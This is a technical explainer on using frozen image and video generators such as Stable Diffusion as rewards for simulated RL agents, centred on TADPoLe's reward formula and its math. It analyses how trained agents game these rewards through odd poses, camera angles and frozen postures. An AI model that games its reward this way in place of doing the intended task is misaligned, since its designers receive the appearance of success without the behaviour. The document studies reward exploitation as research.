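# How agents exploit frozen generative models used as rewards: odd poses, camera tricks, texture-like states and the limits of naturalness terms

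## How a frozen generative model scores an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to make the total reward as large as possible. Much of this research uses physics simulators, where the agent moves the joints of a simulated humanoid, dog or robot arm.

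Writing a reward by hand is easy for standing up, since a program can reward the humanoid for the height of its centre of mass. Kneeling or sitting in the lotus position is harder to put into a formula, and every new behaviour needs a new formula. Several research groups have therefore tried to replace the formula with a sentence, the *prompt*. The simulator can draw a picture of the agent at any moment, and image generators have learned from captioned pictures on the internet which pictures tend to go with which words. With a *frozen generative reward*, a program feeds each picture of the agent to a pretrained image or video generator and computes the reward from the generator's output. "Frozen" means that the generator's weights don't change while the agent learns.

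### One step of training

Luo, He and colleagues (2024) introduced TADPoLe, the system that comes closest to the pure form of the idea, in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*. Suppose the prompt is "a person kneeling" and the body is the humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies. One step then runs as follows.

1. The policy reads the current state of the body and outputs an action.
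2. The simulator works out where the body will be a moment later, and its camera produces an image of that state, the *rendering*.
3. A program mixes random noise into the rendering, at a noise level between 400 and 500 on a scale of 0 to 1,000.
4. A frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator with about 1.3 billion parameters, processes the noisy rendering with the prompt and without it. Each time it outputs a guess at the noise.
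5. The program compares the two guesses with each other and with the true noise, and boils the comparison down to a single number.
6. The learning algorithm stores that number as the reward for the action, and later adjusts the policy towards actions that led to higher totals.

The humanoid takes two million such steps, in episodes of 300. The reward per step is roughly between 0 and 1, and it increases with the distance between the two guesses and with how much the prompt improves the guess.

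The reward needs only one round of noise removal from Stable Diffusion. The model never generates a picture, which would take many rounds, so the whole experiment fits on one graphics card. Luo and colleagues made only one change to suit the model, adding green grass and a blue sky to the simulator so that its frames looked more like photographs.

The program draws fresh noise at every step, so the same pose can earn a slightly different reward each time. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation because repeated runs with the same prompt can end in different behaviours.

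### What a diffusion model computes

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which is to say a network that has learned to remove noise. Training takes a real picture $x$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and blends the two:

$$x_\tau = \alpha_\tau\, x + \sigma_\tau\, \epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the noise level, and $\alpha_\tau$ and $\sigma_\tau$ set the proportions of the blend. The blend is almost all picture when $\tau$ is near 0 and almost all noise when it is near 1,000. The network receives only the blend and the noise level, and outputs a *noise prediction* $\hat\epsilon(x_\tau;\tau)$. Training reduces the squared error $\|\hat\epsilon(x_\tau;\tau)-\epsilon\|^2$ over a very large number of pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts.

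A text-to-image model also accepts a caption $y$. Training blanks the caption out now and then, so a single network learns to make both a *conditional* prediction, with the caption, and an *unconditional* one, without it. When people generate pictures they usually exaggerate the difference between the two:

$$(1+\omega)\,\hat\epsilon(x_\tau;\tau,y) - \omega\,\hat\epsilon(x_\tau;\tau)$$

A larger $\omega$ makes the picture follow the caption more closely but somewhat reduces variety. TADPoLe applies the same pair of predictions to a picture that already exists.

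The remaining notion is *likelihood*. The likelihood of an image, $p(x)$, is the probability density that the model assigns to it. A diffusion model does not output this number. What it does output is closely related to the slope of its logarithm, as Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, explain:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_\tau;\tau) \approx -\sigma_\tau \nabla \log p(x_\tau)$$

The predicted noise points away from more probable images, so subtracting it makes the picture more probable. Subtracting the conditional prediction likewise raises $p(x_\tau \mid y)$, the likelihood of the picture given the caption. So a diffusion model doesn't directly output a score for how well a picture fits a sentence. Researchers have to construct one from noise predictions, and there is more than one way to do it.

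### From 3D objects to agents

The idea of a frozen supervisor comes from DreamFusion, in which Poole and colleagues set out to generate 3D objects from text when hardly any 3D training data existed. An earlier method, Dream Fields, had steered the shape of a 3D scene with CLIP, a model that measures how similar an image and a text are, but Poole and colleagues judged that its objects tended to lack realism. They replaced CLIP with Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. Their program starts with a random 3D scene, renders it from a random camera position, adds noise to the image, and has the frozen Imagen predict that noise using the prompt. The difference between the predicted and true noise gives a correction for each pixel, which the program passes back through the renderer to the 3D scene. Poole and colleagues call Imagen an "efficient, frozen critic".

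A 2023 workshop paper, *Text-Aware Diffusion Policies*, extended the use of a frozen image model as a critic from objects to behaviour. It treats an agent in a simulator as a kind of trainable video renderer, because the agent's actions determine the frames. If a frozen image model can supervise views of a squirrel, it might also supervise frames of a humanoid. TADPoLe is the full version of this proposal.

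Scoring behaviour this way works to a degree. With the prompt "a person standing", TADPoLe's humanoid earned about 254 points on the simulator's hand-written standing reward, which it never saw during training. An agent trained directly on that reward earned about 288. The results for walking were weaker. Because a single frame doesn't show speed, Luo and colleagues switched to a text-to-video model, AnimateDiff, and scored short runs of consecutive frames. That humanoid earned about 146 points, compared with 275 for an agent trained on the hand-written reward.

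Overall, the robot-arm results are poor evidence that the agent learned from the sentence describing the task. On Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer, Luo and colleagues added a plain success signal to the generative reward. An appendix shows that the success signal alone had an average success rate of 50.6% over twelve tasks, while the combination averaged 42.2%. The generative reward did help with opening a door, where the combination succeeded 40% of the time and the success signal alone never did.

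### CLIP rewards and expert-video rewards

Two related families of reward fit into the same training loop and are easy to confuse with TADPoLe's.

A *contrastive reward* comes from a model like CLIP. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers and the text into another, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R(s) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(y)\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(x)}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_L(y)\|\,\|\mathrm{CLIP}_I(x)\|}$$

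where $x$ is the rendering of state $s$, and $\mathrm{CLIP}_L$ and $\mathrm{CLIP}_I$ are the text and image encoders. This involves no noise and no generation. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid this way on eight prompts. Five of them, kneeling and the splits included, succeeded in every trajectory that a human rater checked. Hands on hips succeeded in 64%, and standing on one leg and crossing the arms never did. Under the hand-written standing reward, the CLIP method scored 247 in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, practically level with TADPoLe. The argument for preferring a generator is that it has also learned what images look like in general, and Luo and colleagues hypothesise that this will make the resulting motion more natural as well as closer to the text. CLIP offers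 no $p(x)$ to draw on.

*Video-likelihood rewards* use a generator, often a frozen one, trained on different material from TADPoLe's. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, first train a video model on recordings of experts performing the tasks. They then reward the agent according to how probable its next frame is under that model, plus a bonus for exploring. This reward measures how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the experts'. It requires recordings of the desired behaviour, which TADPoLe is supposed not to need.

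### What came after TADPoLe

The work of 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved away from the untouched generator.

*Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as TADPoLe, kept the reward formula and compared ways of adapting the video model to the simulator. The unadapted model produced an average success rate of 39.8% on nine Meta-World tasks. The best variant reached 68.3% by combining that model's predictions with those of a small second model, trained on 25 expert videos for each of seven tasks. The figures for individual tasks are noisy because each task had only three runs, but the gap in the average is large. For the walking humanoid and dog, an adaptation that used only 20 still images of the body performed best.

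Other groups use the model to generate a target and reward the agent for matching it. In *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a text-to-video model generates a sequence of eight images showing how the task should go. The reward measures how closely the agent's camera images resemble that sequence and how far along it the agent has come. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the agent with a generated goal video, mostly from a video model they finetuned on robot recordings, and add the simulator's own reward. They also ran TADPoLe on five of the harder Meta-World tasks, where it did worse than the other methods. This is limited evidence, because they were testing a rival method and used a different learning algorithm, but it agrees with the weak robot-arm results in TADPoLe's own appendix. *Dream2Reward* (2026)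 takes the approach further by predicting what successful change would look like and comparing the agent's actual transition with that prediction.

Much current robotics work gets its rewards from vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, instead of from image generators. *RoboReward* (2026) finetunes such models to grade robot recordings. Its 8-billion-parameter model had the best overall accuracy of the 22 models on its benchmark, ahead of much larger general-purpose ones. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also generates robot rewards with vision-language models, and cites a series of similar systems from the past two years. *Read It Back* (2026) uses a reward closely related to TADPoLe's, but to train an image generator instead of an agent with a body. Its reward is the probability of the prompt given the image, computed by a frozen multimodal language model.

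A robotics team would therefore no longer choose TADPoLe first. It is still the clearest case for studying what a generator rewards when a sentence is the only description of the task.

### An agent chooses states, not pixels

An agent cannot edit pixels directly to raise its score, which is how people usually imagine image models being exploited. It chooses actions, the simulator's physics turns the actions into states, and the renderer turns the states into images. A humanoid can fold its limbs, fall over, turn its back or, if the camera is fixed, walk out of view, but it cannot tint its own skin or scatter faint patterns over the sky.

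DreamFusion lies somewhere in between, and one of its problems shows how much the set of available images matters. The optimisation could satisfy a prompt for a squirrel by painting a picture of one on a flat surface, so Poole and colleagues had to render some views without colour to discourage this. An agent with a fixed body can choose only among the poses, positions and movements that its joints and gravity allow.

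A TADPoLe agent also learns much less from each rendering than DreamFusion does. In DreamFusion, the diffusion model's output gives a direction of change for every pixel, and the differentiable renderer converts these into changes to the 3D scene. A TADPoLe agent gets only one number per step. It has no access to the generator's gradients, the derivatives that show which changes to the image would raise the score, so it has to learn by trial and error. The learning algorithm, TD-MPC, partly compensates by fitting its own small model of which actions bring which rewards and using it to plan a few steps ahead, but that model can learn only from states the agent has visited.

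From the set-up alone, one would expect few exploits that rely on finely tuned pixel noise and more that a person can recognise in the video, such as strange postures or a convenient angle to the camera. Two million steps give the agent plenty of time to find these visible exploits by chance.

### Exploits, blind spots and exploration failures

When a trained humanoid does something other than what the prompt describes, reward exploitation is one of three possible explanations. The examples that follow and their numbers are invented.

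In one exploit, the prompt is "a person kneeling". A proper kneel scores 0.6 per step, but lying on the back with the shins tucked under scores 0.7, because the folded legs take up more of the picture when seen from the front. Training ends in the lying pose, and a better learning algorithm would find it sooner because it does score higher.

The prompt is "a person walking forwards", and the reward scores each still frame separately. Walking backwards passes through nearly the same poses, so both directions score 0.5, and chance determines which one the agent learns.

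**Exploration failure** can occur even when the reward ranks the end states correctly. Suppose the prompt is "a person doing a handstand", and a handstand would earn 0.9, standing earns 0.4, and every crouch and topple between them earns 0.2. The agent settles on standing and never reaches the handstand.

The *ground-truth return*, the total of a hand-written task reward that the agent does not see in training, may be low in all three cases, but the generative reward of the intended behaviour can tell them apart. For a pose, this reward is simple to obtain. A researcher can put the simulated body into a proper kneel by hand, render it, and compare its score with the trained agent's.

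Published failures are often hard to sort in this way. The clearest near-example of an exploration failure comes from a contrastive reward. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP on MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car must climb out of a valley to a hilltop. With the default plain graphics, the reward peaked in roughly the right place, but training failed. With realistic textures and a second prompt describing the neutral scene, used to filter out irrelevant image features, the reward rose more smoothly towards the summit and training succeeded. Wang and colleagues show a robot arm, trained with the frozen generative reward TADPoLe, that never touches the puck it is meant to pick up. A missed puck and a low return fit three possible explanations: the arm found a posture that scores better than grasping, the puck barely affects the generator's score, or the arm never came close enough to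 learn how a grasp scores.

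## What the text-to-image reward formula pays for

TADPoLe's reward compares three lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion first compresses the rendering into a smaller grid, and the program mixes the noise into that grid. Write $e$ for that noise, $c$ for the conditional noise prediction and $u$ for the unconditional one. Luo and colleagues build two terms from these:

$$r^{\text{align}} = \|c-u\|^2 \qquad\qquad r^{\text{rec}} = \|u-e\|^2 - \|c-e\|^2$$

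The *alignment term* is the squared distance between the two predictions. The *reconstruction term* is the unconditional prediction's error minus the conditional prediction's error, so it is positive when the prompt helps the network find the noise and negative when the prompt misleads it. The reward is a weighted sum of the two, after some squashing:

$$r = \mathrm{symlog}(2000\, r^{\text{align}}) + \mathrm{symlog}(200\, r^{\text{rec}})$$

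The function symlog is a logarithm that also accepts negative numbers, $\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(1+|x|)$. It barely changes small values and compresses large ones. For example, 0.1 becomes 0.095, 100 becomes 4.6 and −100 becomes −4.6.

Luo and colleagues write both terms as squared lengths but call the alignment term a mean squared error, which is a squared length divided by the number of entries. Their program almost certainly computes the mean, because with squared lengths the weights would push the reward far above its usual range of 0 to 1. The signal is therefore small. If the alignment term alone produced a reward of 1, the two predictions would differ by about 0.03 per entry, compared with a typical size of 1 for the noise.

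Luo and colleagues justify the two terms intuitively. They argue that without a prompt, the network moves the noisy image to the nearest clean picture. With a prompt, they say, it does "extra work" to reach a picture that fits the words, provided it detects something relevant in the noise, so a large gap between the two predictions should indicate a match. They intend the reconstruction term to capture naturalness, reasoning that a frame the network can restore exactly must be plausible by the network's standards.

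The following derivation, which is not in the paper, shows more exactly what each term measures. It combines standard identities that hold exactly only for an ideal model, one whose noise predictions have the smallest average error any predictor could achieve.

### The alignment term is a squared slope

An ideal noise prediction is the slope of a log-likelihood multiplied by $-\sigma_\tau$, the relation that DreamFusion relies on. This holds for $u$ with $\log p(x_\tau)$ and for $c$ with $\log p(x_\tau \mid y)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

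$$\nabla \log p(y\mid x_\tau) = \nabla \log p(x_\tau\mid y) - \nabla \log p(x_\tau)$$

The probability of the prompt on its own, $p(y)$, drops out because it doesn't depend on the image. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) treats this identity as the basis of the guidance trick that people use when they generate pictures, and *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) writes it out with the noise scaling included. Subtracting the predictions and squaring gives

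$$c-u = -\sigma_\tau \nabla \log p(y\mid x_\tau) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r^{\text{align}} = \sigma_\tau^2\, \|\nabla \log p(y\mid x_\tau)\|^2$$

The *implicit classifier* $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the prompt given the image. The network wasn't trained to output this probability, but it can be inferred by comparing the network's two predictions. The alignment term measures how steeply the probability changes near the noisy image, not how high it is.

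The alignment term can give a high reward to an image that matches the text poorly. Suppose images vary along a single line from "plainly not kneeling" to "plainly kneeling", and the probability $p$ of "a person kneeling" rises along it in an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The slope of $\log p$ is then proportional to $1-p$, so in suitable units the squared slope is 0.81 at $p=0.1$, 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 at $p=0.9$. In this example the alignment term gives its highest reward to the worst match, because a small change to the image would raise $\log p$ most there.

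Luo and colleagues describe a similar problem in an appendix. When the noise level is too low, they say, the reward may fall as the image matches the text better, because the unconditional prediction already leads back to the original picture and the prompt adds nothing. They treat this as a problem of choosing the noise level. According to the derivation, it comes from the term itself, though moderate noise reduces it. Noise hides part of the evidence, so even for a perfect kneel $p(y \mid x_\tau)$ stays well below 1 and some slope remains.

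One of Luo and colleagues' own visualisations seems to conflict with the "extra work" argument. They added noise at level 500 to frames of a simulated dog that had fallen over, then used Stable Diffusion to remove all the noise with the prompt "a dog walking". The resulting images tended to show a dog upright or walking. When the dog in the original frame really was walking, the model restored the frame fairly accurately. Luo and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the model can distinguish success from failure, which is right for the conditional error $\|c-e\|^2$. The alignment term, however, may well favour failure. If the unconditional prediction leaves the fallen dog on the ground while the conditional one pulls it upright, the gap between them is large because the agent has failed. The visualisation doesn't settle this, since it shows many rounds of noise removal with the prompt,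 while the reward uses one round with and without it.

The gap can also be large when there is no picture at all. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used the length of $c-u$ to find prompts for which Stable Diffusion reproduces a training image. They compared 500 such prompts with 2,000 ordinary ones. At the first step of generation, when the input is pure noise, a single measurement ranked a memorised prompt above an ordinary one 96% of the time. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) offers an explanation: the conditional prediction already reproduces the memorised picture, while the unconditional one stays near the average of all pictures. An agent's prompt is fixed during training, so a gap that came from the prompt alone would raise the reward of every pose equally. But the finding means that a large alignment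 term does not prove that the rendering matches the prompt.

The term also has evidence in its favour. In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) averaged the same squared distance over many noise levels and used it to pick the right caption for a photograph from a set that included captions with the words rearranged. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model in TADPoLe. On a test of relations between objects, with two captions to choose from, this method was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for a CLIP model with the same text encoder and 50.0% for an older score based on the conditional prediction's error. Its accuracy ranged from 14.3% for "covered in" to 84.1% for "wearing".

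That experiment varies the caption for a fixed image, whereas reinforcement learning fixes the caption and searches for the images that score highest. A score can work well for choosing among captions for an ordinary photograph and still be highest for a rendering that looks unlike any photograph.

### The reconstruction term removes naturalness

Luo and colleagues start from the conditional error $\|c-e\|^2$, which they want to be small. Had they stopped there, they would have had a kind of naturalness reward. Kong and colleagues show that for an ideal model the conditional error, averaged over noise and added up over all noise levels with the right weights, equals $-\log p(x\mid y)$ plus a constant. The likelihood of an image given a caption contains the likelihood of the image in general:

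$$\log p(x\mid y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)$$

An agent that minimised the conditional error would therefore have an incentive to produce images that are probable ($\log p(x)$) and that fit the prompt ($\log p(y\mid x)$).

But Luo and colleagues then compare this error with the unconditional one, to check that the prompt actually helps. The unconditional error, added up in the same way, equals $-\log p(x)$ plus the same constant. Taking the difference gives the identity that Kong and colleagues use:

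$$\log p(x\mid y) - \log p(x) = \tfrac12 \int \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\|u-e\|^2 - \|c-e\|^2\big]\, d\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, $\log(\alpha_\tau^2/\sigma_\tau^2)$, and the bracket is the reconstruction term. The left-hand side equals $\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)$, and $p(y)$ is constant for a given prompt. So the reconstruction term also estimates the implicit classifier, but it estimates the value of $\log p(y\mid x)$ rather than its gradient. The left-hand side subtracts unconditional naturalness, $\log p(x)$, which exactly cancels the naturalness in $\log p(x\mid y)$.

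Suppose a proper kneel has $\log p(x\mid y) = -900$ and $\log p(x) = -910$, while a grotesque contortion with the knees towards the camera has $-1400$ and $-1420$. The contortion is far less probable, with or without the prompt. It still scores higher on the reconstruction term, $\log p(x\mid y) - \log p(x)$, with 20 against the kneel's 10, because the prompt raises its log-probability by more.

Human raters found TADPoLe's behaviour more natural than the CLIP method's, but an explicit preference for natural images can't explain this, because neither term of the reward contains one. The simulator's physics may explain some of the difference. The prompt may too, since a captioned picture of a person kneeling usually shows an ordinary kneel. Adding a true $\log p(x)$ term would produce a different reward.

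TADPoLe also samples the integral with only one draw of noise, at one level between 400 and 500. Kong and colleagues found that very low and very high noise contribute almost nothing, so a middle band is a reasonable choice, but it leaves out whatever the prompt explains at other levels. They also point out that an imperfect network can make the estimate too high or too low, because the two errors enter with opposite signs. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the paired predictions, warns that for trained networks $c-u$ is in general not the slope of any classifier. An unexpectedly high reward for a rendering may therefore come from network error as well as from the properties of the formula.

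### How a misdirected prediction can win

Both terms are functions of $c-u$, and a line of algebra makes the connection visible. Since $c-e = (c-u) - (e-u)$,

$$\|c-e\|^2 = \|c-u\|^2 - 2(c-u)\cdot(e-u) + \|e-u\|^2$$

and substituting this into the reconstruction term leaves

$$r^{\text{rec}} = 2\,(c-u)\cdot(e-u) - r^{\text{align}}$$

The vector $e-u$ is the correction that the unconditional prediction needed, and $c-u$ is the change that the prompt made. Their dot product shows whether the prompt moved the prediction in the right direction. The alignment term ignores direction and rewards how far the prompt moved the prediction.

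An example with two-entry vectors shows what can go wrong. Let the unconditional prediction be $u=(0,0)$ and the true noise be $e=(1,0)$. If the prompt corrects the prediction perfectly, the conditional prediction is $c=(1,0)$ and both terms equal 1. If the prompt instead moves the prediction far in an irrelevant direction, say to $c=(0,3)$, the alignment term is 9 and the reconstruction term is $1-10=-9$.

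At this scale, the perfect correction gets a reward of $\ln 2001 + \ln 201 = 12.9$, while the misdirected prediction gets only $\ln 18001 - \ln 1801 = 2.3$. But these rewards are far too large, since TADPoLe's stay roughly between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the squared lengths by 0.0002 brings the rewards near that range, and the misdirected prediction then gets the higher reward.

| Squared lengths multiplied by | Perfect correction, $c=(1,0)$ | Misdirected, $c=(0,3)$ |
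|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.0023 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.38 | 1.22 |

This happens because symlog reduces a tenfold difference in weight to a fixed gap of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, for large values. The reward for the misdirected prediction can never exceed that gap, while the reward for the perfect correction keeps increasing. For small values, symlog changes almost nothing, so the weights of 2,000 and 200 apply in full and the bonus for a long change is ten times the penalty for a useless one. The two predictions get equal rewards at about 2.1, well above the usual range.

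The toy case makes the misdirected change three times as long as the correct one, which could bias the comparison, but a more general result holds for an ideal model. The error in an ideal prediction is unrelated, on average, to anything one could compute from the noisy image, since any such relation could be used to improve the prediction. Kong and colleagues use this *orthogonality principle* to prove that the reconstruction term equals the alignment term on average when images and captions belong together. For images drawn without regard to the prompt, applying the same principle to the unconditional prediction shows that the reconstruction term averages *minus* the alignment term. The average reconstruction term therefore has opposite signs in the two groups, while the alignment term has the same sign in both.

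With TADPoLe's weights and small rewards, a matching image then receives about $2000+200=2200$ times its alignment term, and an unrelated one about $2000-200=1800$ times its own. The unrelated image therefore gets the higher reward if its alignment term is more than 22% larger. The required excess grows as symlog's compression becomes significant, reaching about 70% when the matching image's reward is 1. These figures ignore random variation around the averages. The margin is modest for an agent with two million steps in which to find an image that exceeds it. But unrelated images may have smaller alignment terms in practice, as Luo and colleagues hypothesise, in which case the problem would rarely arise.

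This failure follows from the formula, but Luo and colleagues report no run in which it occurred. They plot only the combined reward, which doesn't show how often a high alignment term occurs with a negative reconstruction term. Logging the two terms separately would show this with little extra work, since the program already computes both.

Luo and colleagues chose symlog for a different reason, to keep rewards on a similar scale across tasks and models. They tested it against four alternatives, with three runs each. The choice made little difference on standing, where agents trained with symlog scored 267 on the simulator's hand-written reward and those trained with the alternatives scored between 237 and 257. It made a large difference on walking, where agents scored 226 with symlog, 135 with subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and 5 with the weighted terms left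 as they were. The score of 5 could have causes other than the one in the toy case, where the misdirected prediction wins at every scale without symlog. All five methods used weights chosen for symlog, which handicaps the other four, and a reward on an awkward scale can by itself keep an algorithm from learning.

### Why the noise level is between 400 and 500

With very little noise, both predictions lead back to the original frame and the prompt hardly matters. With a lot of noise, almost no structure is left, and Luo and colleagues argue that the network then fills in generic shapes with or without the prompt, though the memorised prompts of Wen and colleagues are an exception. At intermediate noise levels, enough of the body is visible for the network to relate it to the prompt, but enough is hidden that the prompt still changes the prediction.

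The paper supports this with two plots of the combined reward against the noise level. One compares a fitting and an unfitting prompt for the same image, and the other compares a fitting and an unfitting image for the same prompt. In both, the rewards nearly coincide at the lowest and highest noise levels and separate in the middle. An exploit depends on how the reward ranks a proper kneel against an odd pose that half resembles one. The plots give little evidence of this because they only compare good matches with clear mismatches.

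Work on diffusion models as image classifiers also gives some support for middle noise levels. These classifiers try several captions on a noisy image and choose the one with the smallest prediction error. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) reports the highest accuracy at level 500, but *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) uses levels 800 to 999 for questions about an object's attributes. The useful level therefore depends on the question, and a level suitable for telling a person from a dog may not be suitable for telling a kneel from a crouch.

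The settings vary within TADPoLe too. For the video version, Luo and colleagues raised the noise range to 500–600. Each frame gets its own noise, so a part of the body hidden in one frame may be visible in the next, and the model can copy it from there without using the prompt. For the robot-arm tasks, the paper reports the same settings as for poses, but the example command in brown-palm's *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning (TADPoLe)*, the group's code repository, starts the noise range at 500 instead of 400.

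Noise also helps protect the reward against exploits that use faint pixel patterns, which people can't see but image classifiers are known to react to. In a middling blend with $\alpha_\tau=0.6$ and $\sigma_\tau=0.8$, a pattern that changes each entry by 0.05 shrinks to 0.03, while the noise in each entry has a typical size of 0.8. Even if a detector knew the pattern exactly and averaged over 400 entries, the remaining noise would be 0.04, still larger than the signal. A leg movement that changes 400 entries by 1 each produces a signal of 0.6 against the same 0.04 of noise.

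The noise protects only against patterns that are weak overall, so one that covers thousands of entries can survive. Compression also happens before the noise is added, so if the compressor reacts strongly to a pattern, the noise comes too late to suppress it. Most importantly, noise does nothing about postures, camera angles or large areas of colour, which are the exploits to worry about because an agent can't paint pixels. All of this is reasoning from the set-up; Luo and colleagues didn't test the reward against deliberately altered renderings.

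### What fresh noise does to the reward

The noise level and the noise both change at every step. The reconstruction term is the more erratic of the two terms because $e$ appears in it directly. Kong and colleagues make the same observation about their estimators, and they drew 100 noise levels per image when they matched captions, whereas TADPoLe draws one.

According to *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, the prediction error for a single prompt varies so much between noise draws that even thousands of draws don't give a usable average. The difference between two prompts on the same draw is much steadier, so the method reuses the same noise for every caption. TADPoLe gets part of this benefit because $c$ and $u$ always use the same noise, but this doesn't help the learning algorithm compare poses, which are scored with different draws.

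An agent that holds one pose for a 300-step episode averages its reward over 300 draws, which cuts the random error in the mean by a factor of about 17. The remaining error is too small to hide a large difference in reward between two poses, but it may hide a small one, in which case the agent settles on one of the poses by chance.

Symlog adds a subtler distortion because the program applies it to each noisy value before averaging. If the weighted reconstruction term is 1 on every draw, the mean symlog is 0.69. If the term alternates between 5 and −3, it still averages 1, but the mean symlog is only 0.20. A pose with a steady score therefore earns more reward than one with the same average score but more variation, whatever the prompt. Even with a perfect network and unlimited draws, the average reward would not equal the implicit classifier.

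### The weight sweep

Luo and colleagues tried five pairs of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, on the humanoid and measured the results with the simulator's hand-written rewards for standing and walking. For small rewards, the formula gives a weight of $w_1 - w_2$ to the squared length of the change that the prompt makes. It gives a weight of $2w_2$ to the dot product of that change with the correction that was needed, which depends on the change's direction.

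| $w_1$ (alignment) | $w_2$ (reconstruction) | Paid for length | Paid for direction | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 200 | 1800 | 400 | 262 | 226 |
| 2000 | 1000 | 1000 | 2000 | 196 | 152 |
| 2000 | 2000 | 0 | 4000 | 218 | 90 |
| 1000 | 2000 | −1000 | 4000 | 240 | 121 |
| 200 | 2000 | −1800 | 4000 | 250 | 3 |

With the alignment weight at 2,000, raising the reconstruction weight from 200 to 1,000 to 2,000 lowered the walking score from 226 to 152 to 90. The standing score fell from 262 to 196, then rose to 218. Luo and colleagues conclude that the alignment term is crucial. The last row of the table supports this for walking, where the humanoid scored almost nothing with little weight on alignment, but not for standing, where it scored 250 with the same weights, the second-best result in the table.

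In walking, the pairs that mostly reward direction did worse, which is mildly surprising after the toy case. They should have done better if rewarding length mainly invited exploits. The reconstruction term may carry more random noise, so that a larger weight on it obscures the signal. The larger weight may also change the overall scale of the reward in a way the learning algorithm handles less well. Or the length of the change may be a decent guide to walking in the states this humanoid visits. The sweep can't separate these explanations.

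The table also can't support fine comparisons. It doesn't report the number of runs or any measure of spread. The walking score of 226 appears again in the symlog comparison, as an average of three runs. In the main experiment, five runs with the same two weights averaged 146, with a standard deviation of 48. A different set of runs shifted the score by 80 points, about as much as the drop from the table's first row to its second. I would trust the collapse to 3, and perhaps the general decline, but the order of the middle rows could easily be luck.

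Two gaps matter more for the question of exploits. No row has either weight at zero, so we can't tell from the sweep what one term does without the other. And the hand-written rewards measure things like a straight spine and forward speed, so we can't use them to tell whether the reconstruction term makes a pose look more natural. Luo and colleagues also used these scores to choose the weights, although the agent itself never received them. For a prompt like "a person kneeling", there is no such score to tune against.

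## Odd and motionless poses that match the prompt

The strangest poses in the TADPoLe paper came from ViCLIP-RM, a contrastive reward that Luo and colleagues built to compare with the video version of their method. The reward is the cosine similarity between the encoded prompt and eight frames encoded by ViCLIP, a relative of CLIP that encodes short videos instead of single images. With the prompt "a person walking", the humanoid learned to take steps, but sideways and in a lopsided pose. With "a dog walking", a simulated dog moved into one pose and stayed in it indefinitely.

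On the simulator's hand-written walking rewards, these agents averaged 25.5 (humanoid) and 14.7 (dog). Video-TADPoLe, the version with a video generator, averaged 145.6 and 60.2, compared with 275.1 and 280.1 for agents trained on the hand-written rewards themselves. The humanoid therefore reached a little over half the score of its directly trained counterpart, and the dog about a fifth. Luo and colleagues write that their dog appears to take steps rather than remain stationary, and its score doesn't support a stronger claim. A dog trained on a reward program written by GPT-3.5, which used sensor readings and no images, scored 63.2.

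The lopsided walk may not be an exploit. Most of the viewers Luo and colleagues asked said it fit the prompt, "a person walking", which mentions neither a direction nor an upright back. It is an exploit only if ViCLIP scores it higher than a normal walk and we also count it as a failure to walk. If ViCLIP scores the two walks equally, it is a blind spot in the model. The walk also can't have been equally good in all five training runs, because the standard deviation of the scores was 40.5, larger than their average. One or two runs probably earned most of the points.

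The frozen dog failed the prompt, as most viewers said. Luo and colleagues also trained a dog that walks, using the hand-written reward, but they don't report its ViCLIP score, so the failure can't be classified.

Neither case shows that contrastive video rewards must fail this way. ViCLIP-RM builds on ViT-L-14, a fairly small version of CLIP. When Rocamonde and colleagues tried four sizes of CLIP on kneeling, the largest had a success rate of 100% and the other three, including ViT-L-14, had 0%. Luo and colleagues also always gave ViCLIP eight frames, but for their own method they tried four window lengths and reported the best one for each task.

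### Why holding still can pay

A reward that scores single frames can't tell a walking dog from a statue of one in mid-stride.

The way rewards add up makes the problem worse. Suppose the frames of a walking dog score between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the phase of the stride, with an average of 0.45. Walking for 300 steps earns 135. Freezing in the best frame for 300 steps earns 180. The numbers are invented, but the inequality behind them holds for any reward $r$ that scores each frame $x_t$ separately:

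$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t)\;\le\;\max_t\, r(x_t)$$

An agent that can hold the pose from the highest-scoring frame of a walk earns at least as much as one that walks, apart from the few steps it takes to get into position, because an average can't exceed its largest value. This is true even if the reward scores every frame correctly. Holding a pose is the right behavior for a prompt like "a person kneeling".

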